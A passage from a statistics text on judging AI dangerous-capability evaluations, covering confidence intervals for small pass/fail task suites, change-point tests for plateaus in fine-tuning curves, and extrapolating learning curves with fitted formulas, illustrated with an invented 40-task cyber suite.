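| Clopper-Pearson | 20.6% to 51.7% | 9% |

The methods give similar intervals for 14 of 40, and they disagree about the danger line because of a difference of less than two points. A developer who decided beforehand to look only at the upper end could use a one-sided 95% bound, which is 48.0% with Wilson's method and 49.2% with Clopper and Pearson's, both below the line. If the true score were 50%, the model would pass 14 or fewer tasks about 4% of the time. This is some evidence that the model is below the line, but Clopper and Pearson's bound leaves less than a point for variation between seeds and for grader errors. These intervals also assume that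 the developer chose the checkpoint in advance, since the best score out of several will be too high on average.

### When the model solves nothing

The normal approximation fails when the model solves none of the tasks. The estimated standard error is then zero, so the interval shrinks to a single point at 0%, even though failing every task does not prove that the model could never succeed.

The exact bound is easy to derive. If the true score is θ, the probability of n failures in a row is (1 − θ)ⁿ. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the θ at which this probability falls to 5%:

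θ = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

When a model solves none of n tasks, the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on its true success rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). The bound is 7.2% for 0 of 40 and 45% for 0 of 5. A model that failed once in each of the five environments of OpenAI's hardest cyber test could therefore still have a true success rate of nearly one half on environments of that kind. An evaluator needs 29 tasks without a success to get the bound below 10%, and 59 to get it below 5%.

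Repeated attempts tighten the bound only for the environments tested. If a model fails ten times in each of five environments, the upper bound on its average success rate in those five is 5.8%, provided the attempts are independent. The bound for other environments can still be as high as 45%, because the model might solve some kinds every time and others never, and five environments are too few to rule that out.

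### How the intervals perform in simulations

A real model's true score is unknown, so researchers check intervals on simulated data. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, drew 100 true success rates evenly from 0 to 100%. For each rate, they generated 200 data sets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions) and counted how often each type of interval contained the true rate. With 100 questions, the 95% normal interval contained it only 92.5% of the time, and it did worse on smaller sets. Wilson intervals, and Bayesian intervals with a uniform prior, came close to 95% at every size. Clopper-Pearson intervals were too wide.

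Arawjo ran a similar comparison with 12 fixed success rates between 2% and 98%, repeating each setting 2,000 times. The table shows how often the nominal 95% intervals contained the true rate.

| Tasks | Normal approximation | Wilson | Jeffreys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 69.1% | 95.6% | 96.3% |
| 30 | 80.3% | 95.9% | 95.0% |
| 50 | 87.5% | 95.2% | 94.7% |
| 80 | 90.1% | 96.0% | 95.4% |
| 100 | 91.3% | 94.6% | 95.1% |

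The normal approximation does so badly here partly because Arawjo included many extreme success rates. A model with a true rate of 2% will usually solve none of 15 tasks, so the interval collapses to the single point zero and misses the true rate. Its lowest coverage in any setting was 17%, compared with 91% for the Wilson interval. Arawjo also drew small samples from the results of large real benchmarks and treated the full benchmark's average as the truth. The normal interval contained that average 84.9% of the time with 15 tasks and 94.9% with 100.

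Both papers recommend Wilson intervals for pass/fail results. Bowyer and colleagues find Bayesian intervals equally acceptable, while Arawjo prefers Wilson to Jeffreys mainly to keep to one statistical framework. Both papers also warn against the bootstrap. This popular method repeatedly redraws tasks from the observed results and measures how much the average changes. It fails for much the same reason as the normal approximation, because a sample with no successes contains none to redraw. Arawjo's software reports no statistics for fewer than 15 tasks, although the Clopper-Pearson guarantee still holds for samples that small.

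Miller recommends the normal approximation for evaluations with many questions, and the same approach extends easily to partial scores, related questions and comparisons between models. Bowyer and colleagues do not dispute that it usually works when its assumptions hold. But they decline to name a sample size at which it becomes safe, and they argue that the alternatives are just as easy to use and no worse on large samples.

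The defence is partly right for a suite like the invented one. If the true score is 35%, the normal interval for 40 tasks contains it 95.2% of the time, by exact binomial calculation. But if the true score is 50%, coverage falls to 91.9%, and the whole interval lies below the danger line 4.0% of the time instead of the intended 2.5%. This error matters particularly to a developer who wants to claim that its model is below the line. The Wilson interval reduces it to 1.9% without requiring more data.

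One objection to the Bayesian alternative is that its result depends on the prior. Bowyer and colleagues tested this by keeping the uniform prior while generating data from models that were nearly all strong or nearly all weak. The Bayesian intervals were sometimes too wide, but their coverage generally did not fall below that of the normal approximation. A developer who used a prior that favoured low scores would have a weaker case that the model lacks the capability, because part of the evidence would be the developer's own prior belief.

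### Repeated attempts and related tasks

Chandrahas (2026) points out in *evalci*, a paper on another statistics package, that the Wilson and Clopper-Pearson intervals both assume independent pass/fail results. Ten attempts at the same task do not meet this assumption. If the developer put 140 successes in 400 attempts into Wilson's formula, it would get an interval from 30.5% to 39.8%. The implied standard error is about 2.4 points, which is too small for the wider target (5.8) and too large for the fixed suite (1.6). The developer should average the ten results for each task, then compute the standard error from the 40 averages. For the wider target, this gives an interval of roughly 24% to 46%.

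Different tasks can also be related. Several cyber tasks may use the same vulnerable program, for instance, so that a model which understands the program solves them all. Miller adapts a correction from the social sciences, the clustered standard error. If SE₀ is the ordinary standard error, sᵢ the score on task i and s̄ the mean score, then

SE² = SE₀² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄),

where the sum runs over every ordered pair of different tasks i and j in the same group. When the model tends to pass or fail related tasks together, these products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one. On MGSM, which contains the same mathematics questions in many languages, the ratio was 1.88, and on another reading test, RACE-H, it was only 1.10.

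If the invented suite consisted of ten groups of four tasks, with a correlation of 0.3 between results in the same group, the variance would be 1.9 times as large. The standard error with one attempt per task would rise from 7.5 to 10.4 points. If the model always passed or failed all four tasks in a group, the suite would provide only as much information as ten independent tasks, and the standard error would be 15 points.

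Ten groups are also too few for the formula to work reliably. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations of grouped questions, normal intervals with clustered standard errors missed the true score too often on small data sets. Only a Bayesian model that included the grouping had the right coverage at every size. The same Bayesian model can handle repeated attempts if the evaluator treats each task as a group. Its two unknowns are the overall score θ and a number d that determines how similar the tasks are. Each task's success probability comes from a Beta(dθ, d(1 − θ)) distribution, so the number of passes at that task follows a beta-binomial distribution. The variance between tasks is θ(1 − θ)/(d + 1), so the invented model corresponds to a d of about 0.86.

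To compute the interval, Bowyer and colleagues draw 10,000 pairs of θ and d from their priors, weight each pair by how probable it makes the observed passes, and take the middle 95% of the weighted values of θ, all in a fraction of a second. Chandrahas's package instead uses a bootstrap that redraws whole tasks with all their attempts, which preserves the grouping of attempts by task. Given how the bootstrap performed in both sets of simulations, though, it is a risky choice for 40 tasks.

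### Reading a slope from the error bars

The developer cannot reliably judge the slope by eye from the intervals at each point. The Wilson intervals for the invented curve are 4% to 23% at 1,000 examples, 11% to 35% at 2,000, 16% to 43% at 4,000, 20% to 48% at 8,000, and 22% to 50.5% at both 16,000 and 32,000. A straight line that climbs from 20% to 45%, at 5 points per doubling, passes through all six. A flat line at 22.5% does too, even though chance is very unlikely to explain the rise from 4 tasks to 14.

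The error bars are misleading because all the checkpoints attempted the same tasks. If the suite is unusually hard, every score is too low, and much of this shared error cancels when the developer subtracts one score from another. Miller therefore recommends computing the standard error from the differences on each task. For the last two checkpoints, this gives 6.1 points, the figure from the earlier test for negligible growth. Combining the two separate standard errors as if the checkpoints had attempted different tasks would give 10.7 points.

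The paired standard error still relies on the normal approximation and has the same weakness as before on small suites. If the last two checkpoints had solved exactly the same 14 tasks, every difference and the standard error would be zero, and the developer could claim a plateau with any margin, however small. For paired pass/fail data, Arawjo recommends an interval by Bonett and Price, whose worst-case coverage in the simulations was 91.7%, compared with 89.0% for Bowyer and colleagues' Bayesian method. The interval adds one imaginary gained task and one imaginary lost task before computing the difference, and divides by n + 2 instead of n.

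If the model gains three tasks and loses three, this method raises the one-sided upper bound on growth from about 10 to 11 points per doubling. If it gains one and loses one, the bound rises from 5.8 to 7.8 points. Even if no result changed, the bound would still be 5.5 points. That exceeds the developer's margin of 5, so with 40 tasks and one attempt at each, two equal scores cannot establish a plateau, whichever tasks the model solved.

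## Change-point tests for a bend in the curve

Comparing only the last two of the developer's six checkpoints ignores most of the data. Across all six, the gains shrank steadily from four tasks per doubling to none. The developer can use a change-point test to check whether this slowdown is more than noise. A change point is the level of effort at which the curve's slope changes.

### Fitting a line with a bend

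Let x be the number of doublings since 1,000 examples, so that the six checkpoints are at x = 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Steady growth means that the score follows a straight line:

y = α + βx.

Segmented regression adds a term that comes into play only after the change point ψ:

y = α + βx + δ(x − ψ)₊,

where (x − ψ)₊ equals x − ψ to the right of ψ and zero to the left. The slope is β before the change point and β + δ after it, and the two lines meet at ψ. If δ = −β, the curve is flat from ψ onwards.

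An ordinary least-squares line through the invented scores starts at 14.2% and rises 5.0 points per doubling. It is about 4 points too high at both ends and up to 3 points too low in the middle. To judge whether these gaps are large, the developer divides each by the standard error of that score (4.7 to 7.5 points), squares the results and adds them up. The total, called the chi-squared misfit, is about 1.5. With six scores and two fitted numbers, there are 4 degrees of freedom, so noise alone would produce a misfit above 9.5 only 5% of the time. The scores are therefore quite compatible with steady growth.

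The developer then fits lines that rise and go flat, trying each possible change point in turn.

| Flat from | Rise before that, points per doubling | Misfit |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 examples | 20.0 | 3.6 |
| 4,000 | 11.4 | 0.8 |
| 8,000 | 7.8 | 0.2 |
| 16,000 | 5.9 | 0.7 |
| Never (straight line) | 5.0 | 1.5 |

The line that goes flat at 8,000 fits best, but it reduces the misfit by less than 1.5. No curve could reduce it by more than 1.5, because a misfit can't fall below zero. If the developer had known the change point in advance and left the slope after it free, the model would have one more parameter than the straight line. The reduction would then need to exceed 3.84 to be significant at the 5% level.

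For pass/fail data it is more natural to put the bend on the log-odds of success, where p is the probability of solving a task:

log(p/(1 − p)) = α + βx + δ(x − ψ)₊.

The developer fits this version by maximum likelihood and measures the improvement from adding a bend as twice the gain in log-likelihood. Muggeo (2008) describes *segmented*, software that fits both versions. In the example, the best line without a bend raises the odds of success by about 30% per doubling. Its misfit is about 2.1, so again no bend can improve the fit by 3.84. The choice of scale matters more near 0% or 100%, because a straight line in log-odds, when plotted as a percentage, gets steeper as it leaves 0% and flattens as it nears 100%.

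### Why the usual critical value is too low

If growth is steady, δ is zero and ψ drops out of the equation, because a bend of size zero gives the same curve whether it is placed at 4,000 examples or 16,000. The standard theory behind the value 3.84 assumes that every parameter affects the curve under the null hypothesis, so it doesn't apply here. Andrews (1993), in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point*, gives this as the reason such tests have nonstandard distributions. *Likelihood Asymptotics in Nonregular Settings* (2022), a review of these problems, notes that the chi-squared distribution applies again if the change point is fixed.

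To avoid the difficulty, the developer might describe a straight line as a curve whose change point lies at the very end. This gives the change point's location a meaning under the null hypothesis, but it puts the location at the edge of its permitted range and leaves the size of the change without a meaning. *Asymptotics for likelihood ratio tests of boundary points with singular information* (2026) works through this approach for a change in the average of a series.

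At any single candidate point, noise will look like a significant bend 5% of the time. The developer tries many points and keeps the most favourable one, which raises the chance of a false finding. Muggeo reports that ordinary p-values lead to false findings three to five times as often as they should.

Particle physicists face the same problem when they look for a new particle of unknown mass. Davies's *Seminars and Conference Papers* cites one of the papers that announced the Higgs boson, in which the signal was 5.9 standard deviations above background at the mass where it appeared. The significance fell to about 5.1 standard deviations after correcting for the search from 110 to 600 GeV. The correction raised the probability of noise producing such a signal nearly a hundredfold.

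### Three ways to allow for the search

Robert Davies, a statistician, published a general correction in 1987, and Muggeo's software uses it. At each candidate point the developer computes S(ψ), the estimated change in slope divided by its standard error. Let M be the largest drop in slope on this scale, and V the total distance that S moves up and down as ψ runs across the candidates. The corrected p-value is

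p ≈ Φ(−M) + V × exp(−M²/2) / √(8π),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The first term is the ordinary p-value for the best point. The second grows with V because an S that moves around a lot has more separate opportunities to reach a high value by chance. The formula is an upper bound, so the test is slightly conservative.

For the invented curve, M is about 1.15 and V about 0.41. The ordinary p-value for a drop in slope is 0.13, and Davies's correction raises it to 0.17. R Documentation's *Testing for a change in the slope* recommends the linear-model version for small samples, while the logistic version relies on large-sample theory. The linear version comes from Davies (2002), *Hypothesis testing when a nuisance parameter is present only under the alternative*, which extended the method to data whose noise level must be estimated.

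Andrews tabulated critical values for the largest improvement found in a search over candidate change points. For one changing parameter, Andrews's corrigendum (2003) gives a 5% critical value of 3.79 when the midpoint of the data is the only candidate, which matches the ordinary 3.84 within simulation error. The value rises to 8.68 when the search covers the middle 70% of the data and to 9.71 when it covers the middle 90%.

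These values are for long series and for a parameter that jumps, so they are too strict for a bend in six checkpoints. For six equally noisy checkpoints and a possible bend anywhere between 2,000 and 16,000 examples, Davies's formula gives a critical value of about 5.8 if V takes its average value under steady growth. A developer who used 3.84 instead would wrongly detect a bend about 14% of the time when growth is steady.

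The parametric bootstrap needs no table. The developer simulates many curves that have no bend and checks how often the search finds one as convincing as the one in the real data:

1. Fit the model without a bend to the real results.
2. Fit the model with a bend at every candidate point, and record the largest improvement, T.
3. Use the fitted model without a bend to generate a new set of passes and failures.
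4. Repeat the fits on the simulated results, including the whole search, and record the largest improvement, T*.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 several thousand times. The p-value is the share of simulations in which T* is at least as large as T.

People get step 4 wrong when they test each simulated curve only at the point that looked best in the real one. The simulation then leaves out the search for the best point, so the p-value is too small again.

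*Regression Kink With an Unknown Threshold* (Hansen, 2015) uses a similar algorithm that simulates noise by multiplying the observed residuals by random numbers. That suits Hansen's 218 years of American economic data, but six residuals give very little information about the noise. For pass/fail results, the developer can simulate the noise from the binomial distribution instead.

Hansen's example shows how much the correction can matter. In the best fit, economic growth slowed once government debt passed 44% of national income, and the test statistic was 5.66. The p-value would have been about 0.02 if that threshold had been known in advance, but the bootstrap p-value was 0.15. Hansen called the result inconclusive rather than evidence of no bend, because in simulations the test detected a bend of the estimated size only about 70% of the time.

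There may be no test that beats these in every case. Andrews and Ploberger (1995), in *Admissibility of the Likelihood Ratio Test When a Nuisance Parameter is Present*, prove that when the noise is normal and its size is known, no other test is at least as good as the likelihood-ratio test against every kind of bend and better against some. A different statistic is therefore unlikely to make up for having only six noisy points.

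### Allowing for the shared tasks

Every checkpoint attempted the same 40 tasks, so the six scores share much of their error. The calculation so far has treated them as independent, and its binomial standard errors therefore overstate the noise relevant to detecting a bend.

With 15% of tasks changing outcome between the last two checkpoints, the paired standard error was 6.1 points instead of 10.7, so the variance of the difference is about a third as large. If the noise shrinks in the same proportion at every checkpoint, every misfit roughly triples. The straight line's misfit becomes 4.6, still well under 9.5, and the best bend improves the fit by about 4. That improvement would be just significant if the change point were known in advance, but it is less than the 5.8 needed after a search.

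The evidence for a bend is weaker under a slightly different assumption, that the remaining noise is the same size at every checkpoint (about 4.3 points). The straight line's misfit is then only 3.1, so no bend can improve the fit by even 3.84. The results differ because proportional shrinking makes the low early scores very precise. Davies's p-value for a drop in slope is about 0.04 under proportional noise and 0.07 under equal noise. A developer could therefore choose the noise assumption that gave the result they wanted, and either choice would be defensible.

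The bootstrap can handle shared tasks more directly. The developer gives each task its own difficulty, added to the log-odds at every checkpoint, and in step 3 draws 40 new difficulties before generating the results. An unusually easy or hard set of tasks then shifts all the simulated checkpoints together, as it does the real ones. The bootstrap still can't show how much the bend would move with another training seed.

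Even if there is a bend, its location is very uncertain. Hansen recommends an interval that contains every change point whose misfit is within a cutoff of the lowest misfit. With independent noise and the usual cutoff of 3.84, that interval includes every row of the table above, from 2,000 examples to a curve that never goes flat. With proportional noise, it shrinks to roughly 4,000 examples and above, and whether it includes the straight line depends on small details of the fit.

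### Methods for longer series

Some well-known change-point methods need far more points than an evaluator normally has. A CUSUM test adds up the deviations from a fitted model in order and checks whether the running total moves far from zero. For the invented curve's deviations from its straight line, the running total is −4.2, −3.3, 0, 3.3, 4.2, 0. A flattening curve produces this dip and hump, but six deviations can easily do so by chance. In a long series, random deviations mostly cancel, while those caused by a real change add up.

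The economists Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron developed a method for finding several change points in a series. It fits each segment between change points separately and selects the set of change points with the smallest total misfit. This could help with a curve that levels off for a while and then rises again. But each segment needs enough points for its own fit. The fitted lines also don't have to meet, so the result can show a sudden jump where the curve bends smoothly.

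*Detecting A Single Change-point* (2022) illustrates a CUSUM test that requires at least 25 observations on each side of the change. The simulations in *Retrospective change-point detection and estimation in multivariate linear models* (2011) used between 100 and 1,200 observations, and change points near either end were harder to locate. This is a problem for evaluators, because a plateau claim is about the right-hand end of the curve.

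A developer could save 100 checkpoints from one run, since storage is fairly cheap. Testing them all on 40 tasks would take 4,000 attempts, or 8,000 hours at two hours each. Neighbouring checkpoints are also nearly the same model, so 100 of them provide less information than 100 separate training runs. If the checkpoints were evenly spaced by number of examples, only a quarter would fall before 8,000 examples, where most of the rise occurred.

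### What a bend leaves open

Suppose a much larger suite showed a clear bend, with growth falling from 8 points per doubling to 3. Every test above would correctly reject steady growth, but a model at 35% would still reach the danger line after five more doublings, at about a million examples. The tests compare the slopes before and after the bend, while a plateau claim depends only on the slope after it.

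The developer can estimate that slope from the segmented fit. If every score has noise of 4.3 points and the change point is fixed at 8,000 examples, the estimate is 0.7 points per doubling, with a one-sided 95% upper bound of 5.3. This bound is much tighter than the 10 points from the last two checkpoints alone, because the fit uses all six scores and assumes a straight line on each side of the bend, but it still exceeds the 5-point margin. The bound is 5.5 if the change point is at 4,000 examples and 6.5 if it is at 16,000. A developer who doesn't know where the bend is should report at least the largest of these three bounds.

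Choosing the change point from the same data makes such bounds too tight. Hansen's nominal 90% intervals for the slope after the bend contained the true slope only about 81% of the time when calculated the ordinary way, and 86% to 88% of the time with his preferred bootstrap. *Testing for a Change in Mean After Changepoint Detection* (2019) describes a test that accounts for this choice when the change is in an average. The test compares the observed change only with data sets in which the search would have picked the same change points.

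It is also easy to assume the flat segment by accident. Muggeo uses measurements of a growing plant organ to show how to force the line after the last change point to be level. The software then reports a final slope of exactly zero with no standard error, because it never estimated that slope. A developer who fits a line that goes flat, finds a good fit and reports a plateau has also assumed the flat segment. In the invented example, the level line at 8,000 examples fits very well, but a line that kept rising by 3 points per doubling would too.

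Another of Muggeo's examples provides adequate evidence of a flat segment, in this case before the bend. The data give the share of babies born with Down syndrome by mother's age, and the fitted log-odds turn upwards at about 31 years. Before that age, the 95% interval for the slope allows a rise in the odds of at most about 2% per year, compared with an estimated 30% per year afterwards. The flat segment is credible because the interval rules out any rise comparable to the later one. Very few evaluators could get an interval that narrow from a few dozen tasks.

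With a large enough suite the opposite problem appears, since a test for any change at all will eventually detect a trivial one. Dette and Wied (2014), in *Detecting relevant changes in time series models*, therefore test for a change larger than a stated size Δ. If θ₁ and θ₂ are the values before and after the change point, the hypotheses are

- Null hypothesis: |θ₁ − θ₂| ≤ Δ
- Alternative: |θ₁ − θ₂| > Δ

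Dette and Wied's method builds on the CUSUM, the running total of deviations from the series' overall average. If the average changes once, the expected CUSUM forms a triangle with its peak at the change point and a height proportional to the size of the change. Dette and Wied square the CUSUM, average it over the series and rescale the result to estimate the squared change. They reject the null hypothesis if this estimate exceeds Δ² by more than 1.645 standard errors. The estimate is approximately normal in long series, so the test needs no special table of critical values.

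If the test is applied to slopes, rejecting this null hypothesis would show that growth had slowed by more than Δ. That would not establish a plateau, because a slope that started at 10 points per doubling could fall by more than 4 and still be positive. Dette and Wied's version for regression also assumes that the explanatory variable behaves the same way before and after the change, but on an effort curve, effort is always higher after the change than before it.

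The reversed test would be more useful to an evaluator. Dette and Wied point out that swapping the two hypotheses makes it possible to show, with a controlled error rate, that any change is smaller than Δ, as an equivalence test does for two checkpoints. A developer with a long run of checkpoints beyond a suspected bend could use this test to show that the average score did not shift by more than a chosen amount there. The result would apply only to the range of effort tested, and the test assumes one abrupt shift, whereas scores usually rise gradually.

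*Multiscale detection of practically significant changes in a gradually varying time series* (2025) drops that assumption. Its null hypothesis is that a smoothly changing average never moves more than Δ from its earlier long-term level, so rejecting it would be a warning that a supposed plateau had ended. The paper also proposes a way to choose Δ from the data, but a developer making a safety claim should not use it, because the developer has to choose Δ before seeing the scores.

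## Fitting and extrapolating the curve

A change-point test can only show whether growth slowed within the range of effort the developer tried, and an attacker may be able to do much more training than that. To estimate the score at 256,000 examples from checkpoints that stop at 32,000, the developer has to choose a formula for the curve, fit it to the six scores and extend it. Several common formulas fit the invented scores about equally well but give different answers about whether the model ever reaches the danger line.

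### The common formulas

Let x be the effort in thousands of examples and y the score in percent. Log-linear growth is the straight line from the change-point tests:

y = a + b log₂ x

Here a is the score at 1,000 examples and b is the gain per doubling. The formula has no upper limit. In the invented example, the predicted score would pass 100% at about 147 million examples, so the formula can only describe part of a curve.

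The power law with a ceiling is

y = A − B x^(−c)

where A is the ceiling, B is the distance below the ceiling at 1,000 examples, and c determines how quickly that distance shrinks. Each doubling of effort multiplies the remaining distance by 2^(−c). If c is 0.74, the factor is 0.6, so each doubling closes 40% of the gap.

In an exponential approach to a ceiling, the gap shrinks with each additional example instead of each doubling:

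y = A − B e^(−x/τ)

A is again the ceiling, B is the gap at zero effort, and τ is the extra effort that reduces the gap to 37% of its size. On a logarithmic axis, this curve bends quite sharply and then looks flat.

Finally, the logistic curve in log effort is S-shaped:

y = A / (1 + (m/x)^s)

The curve reaches half its ceiling A at effort m, and s determines its steepness. Some researchers estimate A from the data, while others fix it at 100%.

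The power law, the exponential and the logistic with a free A allow a ceiling below 100%. The log-linear formula and the logistic with A fixed at 100% do not, because any upward slope eventually takes the score to 100% or arbitrarily close to it. A developer who fits only these two rules out a permanent plateau before looking at the data.

| Formula | Ceiling | Misfit | Score at 256,000 examples | Reaches 50% at |
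|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-linear | none | 1.5 | 54% | 144,000 |
| Logistic, ceiling fixed | 100% | 2.1 | 60% | 91,000 |
| Power law | 37% | 0.1 | 37% | never |
| Exponential | 35% | 0.1 | 35% | never |
| Logistic, ceiling free | 36% | under 0.1 | 36% | never |

The power law in the table is y = 37 − 27x^(−0.74). The straight line fits acceptably too, and it crosses the danger line at about 4.5 times the largest effort tried. (With three fitted numbers and six scores, independent noise would typically leave a misfit of about 3. The much smaller values here partly reflect the shared tasks, as in the change-point tests.)

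A theory of learning may not tell the developer which of these formulas to use. Novikov (2026), in *Learning Curves in Natural and Artificial Systems*, derives most of them under different assumptions from a single model, in which a learner meets situations at random and masters them one by one. If there are K equally common situations and the learner masters each at the first encounter, then after t encounters the chance that the next situation is familiar is 1 − (1 − 1/K)^t, which is close to an exponential curve. If a few situations are common and very many are rare, the curve follows a power law, because the rare ones take a long time to appear. If the chance of mastering something new is proportional to what the learner already knows, the curve is logistic.

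In this model, the curve levels off below 100% when the learner also forgets. If an encounter leads to mastery with probability w and to forgetting with probability u, the ceiling is w/(w + u), even though the learner is capable of mastering every situation. Novikov concludes that the mechanism cannot be inferred from the shape of the curve. He also notes that scoring each action as right or wrong can turn an exponential curve into a logistic one, so pass/fail grading may affect which formula fits. The model leaves out generalisation and transfer between skills, both of which matter a great deal in language models.

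Studies of real learning curves do not settle the choice either. *The Shape of Learning Curves*, a review by Viering and Loog (2021), reports that well-behaved curves often follow a power law or an exponential, but that no universal model can be identified. For many problems, it recommends a formula that allows some error to remain however much data there is, which means a ceiling below 100%. It also recommends trying several formulas and reporting how well the best one fits. The review mostly covers models trained separately on data sets of different sizes, so it is only indirect evidence about checkpoints from a single run.

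### Why the ceiling is so uncertain

Even a developer who is sure that the scores follow a power law cannot determine its ceiling from these six scores, because a curve with a higher ceiling and a smaller exponent fits almost as well. For each ceiling below, the other two parameters take roughly their best-fitting values.

| Ceiling A | Exponent c | Misfit | Score at 32,000 | Score at 256,000 | Reaches 50% at |
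|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37% | 0.74 | 0.1 | 35% | 37% | never |
| 50% | 0.35 | 0.3 | 38% | 44% | never quite |
| 60% | 0.24 | 0.6 | 39% | 47% | about 670,000 |
| 100% | 0.11 | 1.0 | 40% | 52% | about 180,000 |

The curves differ by only 5 points at 32,000 examples, less than the score's standard error of 7.5 points. At 256,000 examples, they differ by 15 points. The power law becomes a straight line in log effort as its ceiling rises without limit and its exponent approaches zero, so log-linear growth is a limiting case of the power-law family.

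More checkpoints between 1,000 and 32,000 examples would do little to distinguish the curves, because they nearly coincide there. Training on more examples would help more, since at 128,000 examples the curve with a 37% ceiling predicts a score of 36% and the curve with a 100% ceiling predicts 48%. With 40 tasks, that gap is still only about one and a half standard errors.

The estimated ceiling also changes as more scores come in. If the developer had stopped after four checkpoints, at 8,000 examples, the best-fitting power law would have had a ceiling of about 46%. Two more checkpoints with scores of 35% lowered it to 37% or 38%.

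### Comparing formulas

The three-parameter formulas fit better than the straight line, but an extra parameter nearly always improves the fit. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) adds a penalty for each parameter:

AIC = −2 ln L + 2k

L is the highest likelihood the formula can give the data, and k is the number of fitted parameters. If the noise is normal and its size is known, the first term equals the misfit plus a constant that is the same for every formula, so the developer can compare the misfit plus 2k. This is 1.5 + 4 = 5.5 for the straight line and 0.1 + 6 = 6.1 for the power law. Lower is better, so the straight line is slightly ahead. All five formulas lie between 5.5 and 6.1, and a common rule of thumb is to ignore differences below about 2.

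Strictly, AIC requires a fit that gives more weight to the more precise scores. Weighting lowers the straight line's misfit to 1.4 and makes the line steeper, so that it reaches the danger line at about 114,000 examples instead of 144,000. Two reasonable ways of fitting a straight line therefore give estimates about 30,000 examples apart.

The ranking also depends on the assumed noise. If the shared tasks triple every misfit, as they did under one assumption in the change-point tests, the line's AIC rises to 8.6 and the power law's to 6.3. The ceiling is then ahead by a little over 2, which is still weak evidence. Under any noise assumption, AIC estimates how well a formula would fit new scores at the same levels of effort, so a formula that fits well at those levels can still be badly wrong at 256,000 examples.

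Viering and Loog recommend a more direct check: fit the formula to part of the curve and test it on the rest. Suppose the developer fits the first four checkpoints and predicts the last two, where the model scored 35% both times. The straight line predicts 41% and 49%, while the power law predicts 36% and 39%. The power law is closer both times, but the line's final prediction has a standard error of about 13 points once the noise in the first four scores and the last one is included. Its 14-point miss would therefore not be unusual if the straight line were correct.

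### Uncertainty in the forecast

Curve-fitting software usually prints a standard error for each parameter. The standard error for a ceiling can be very misleading, because it is calculated as if the fit got worse at the same rate above and below the estimate. In the example, the fit gets worse quickly as the ceiling drops below 35% but hardly at all as it rises.

A profile likelihood shows this asymmetry. The developer fixes the ceiling at one value, refits the other parameters, records the misfit, and repeats this for every possible ceiling. The ceilings whose misfit is within 3.84 of the lowest form an approximate 95% interval. For the invented scores, this interval runs from about 26% to 100%. Tripling the misfits to allow for shared tasks raises the lower end to about 30% but leaves the upper end at 100%.

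Bootstrap bands show the uncertainty in the whole curve. The developer simulates new results from the fitted formula, with a separate difficulty for each task as in the bootstrap for a bend, and refits the formula to them. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the refitted curves at each level of effort forms the band.

For a straight line, a standard formula gives nearly the same band without simulation. At 256,000 examples, the weighted line predicts 56%, with a band from about 38% to 75% if the scores are independent. The band around the exponential would be much lower because that curve flattens so early. Neither band accounts for the possibility that the fitted curve has the wrong shape, which is one of the largest sources of uncertainty in this example.

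A Bayesian fit, with a prior for each parameter, works even when the data are weak, but the result then largely reflects the prior. The invented scores are only about 1.5 times as probable under the best power law with a ceiling of 37% as under the best with a ceiling of 100%. A developer who began with even odds between those two ceilings would end at about three to two in favour of 37%. Results from harmless tasks, on which the same training method ran for much longer, could justify a more informative prior. Without such evidence, the developer should show the forecast under several priors, including one that favours high ceilings.

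The developer can also average the forecasts of several formulas, with weights proportional to exp(−AIC/2). The log-linear formula then gets 25% of the weight and the other four get between 18% and 20% each. The average forecast for 256,000 examples is about 45%, which is not close to any of the individual forecasts. The total weight of the formulas that cross the danger line, about 44%, is more informative. But it depends on which formulas the developer includes, and rises to 70% on the same data without the exponential and the logistic with a free ceiling.

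### How well extrapolation has worked

The most relevant evidence comes from reinforcement learning on harmless mathematics problems. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, trained models for up to 100,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one hour of work by one graphics processor). They fitted a logistic curve in log effort with a free ceiling:

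R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the share of attempts that succeed, R₀ is its starting value and C is the computation used. C_mid is the computation at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B is the steepness of the curve. The score at each point came from 16 attempts at each of 1,000 problems that the model had not trained on.

Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their longest run, and the forecast closely matched the second 50,000. For a larger model, they forecast from 16,000 to 45,000 GPU-hours with similar success. To measure the error on the ceiling, they repeated one training run three times. The fitted ceilings varied by at most 1.5 percentage points in either direction, and they adopted an error margin of 2 points.

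That margin covers differences between runs of one training method, but not the choice of formula, which mattered far more. When Khatri and colleagues fitted a power law to the same long run, the estimated ceiling was 100% if the fit started at 1,500 GPU-hours and 74% if it started at 5,000. The logistic curve gave 64.5% from either starting point, and the model's success rate levelled off near 65%.

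The two formulas become the same at high effort, since the logistic curve approaches A − D/C^B, where D is a constant. They differ at low effort, where the power law drops without limit and the logistic curve levels out. The early scores therefore distorted the power law's estimate of a ceiling that the model reached much later. Khatri and colleagues could see which formula was right because their run was so long, but a developer with six checkpoints near the bend could not.

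Most fits also left out the first 1,500 GPU-hours, partly because runs often levelled off too soon in this phase, especially with less stable training methods. An evaluator who stopped there might have reported a plateau. Changes to the method could also raise the ceiling. For example, using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the fitted ceiling from 52% to 61%.

Theory allows growth with a ceiling and, over a limited range, growth without one. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) model reinforcement learning as a shift in how often a language model uses each of its problem-solving strategies. They derive two approximations to the effort curve from this model, one logistic in log effort and one log-linear. When they tested fitted curves on later parts of training, the forecasts varied in reliability with the training data and the subject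 of the test.

Two other studies extrapolated how an agent's score rises as it works on a task for longer. Neither involved fine-tuning, but the statistical problem is similar. *EdgeBench* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gave five models 134 long tasks in science, software, mathematics, games and other fields. Each model worked on each task for 12 hours, in three separate runs, and could submit solutions and get feedback along the way. The score at any time was the best so far, so an individual curve could not fall.

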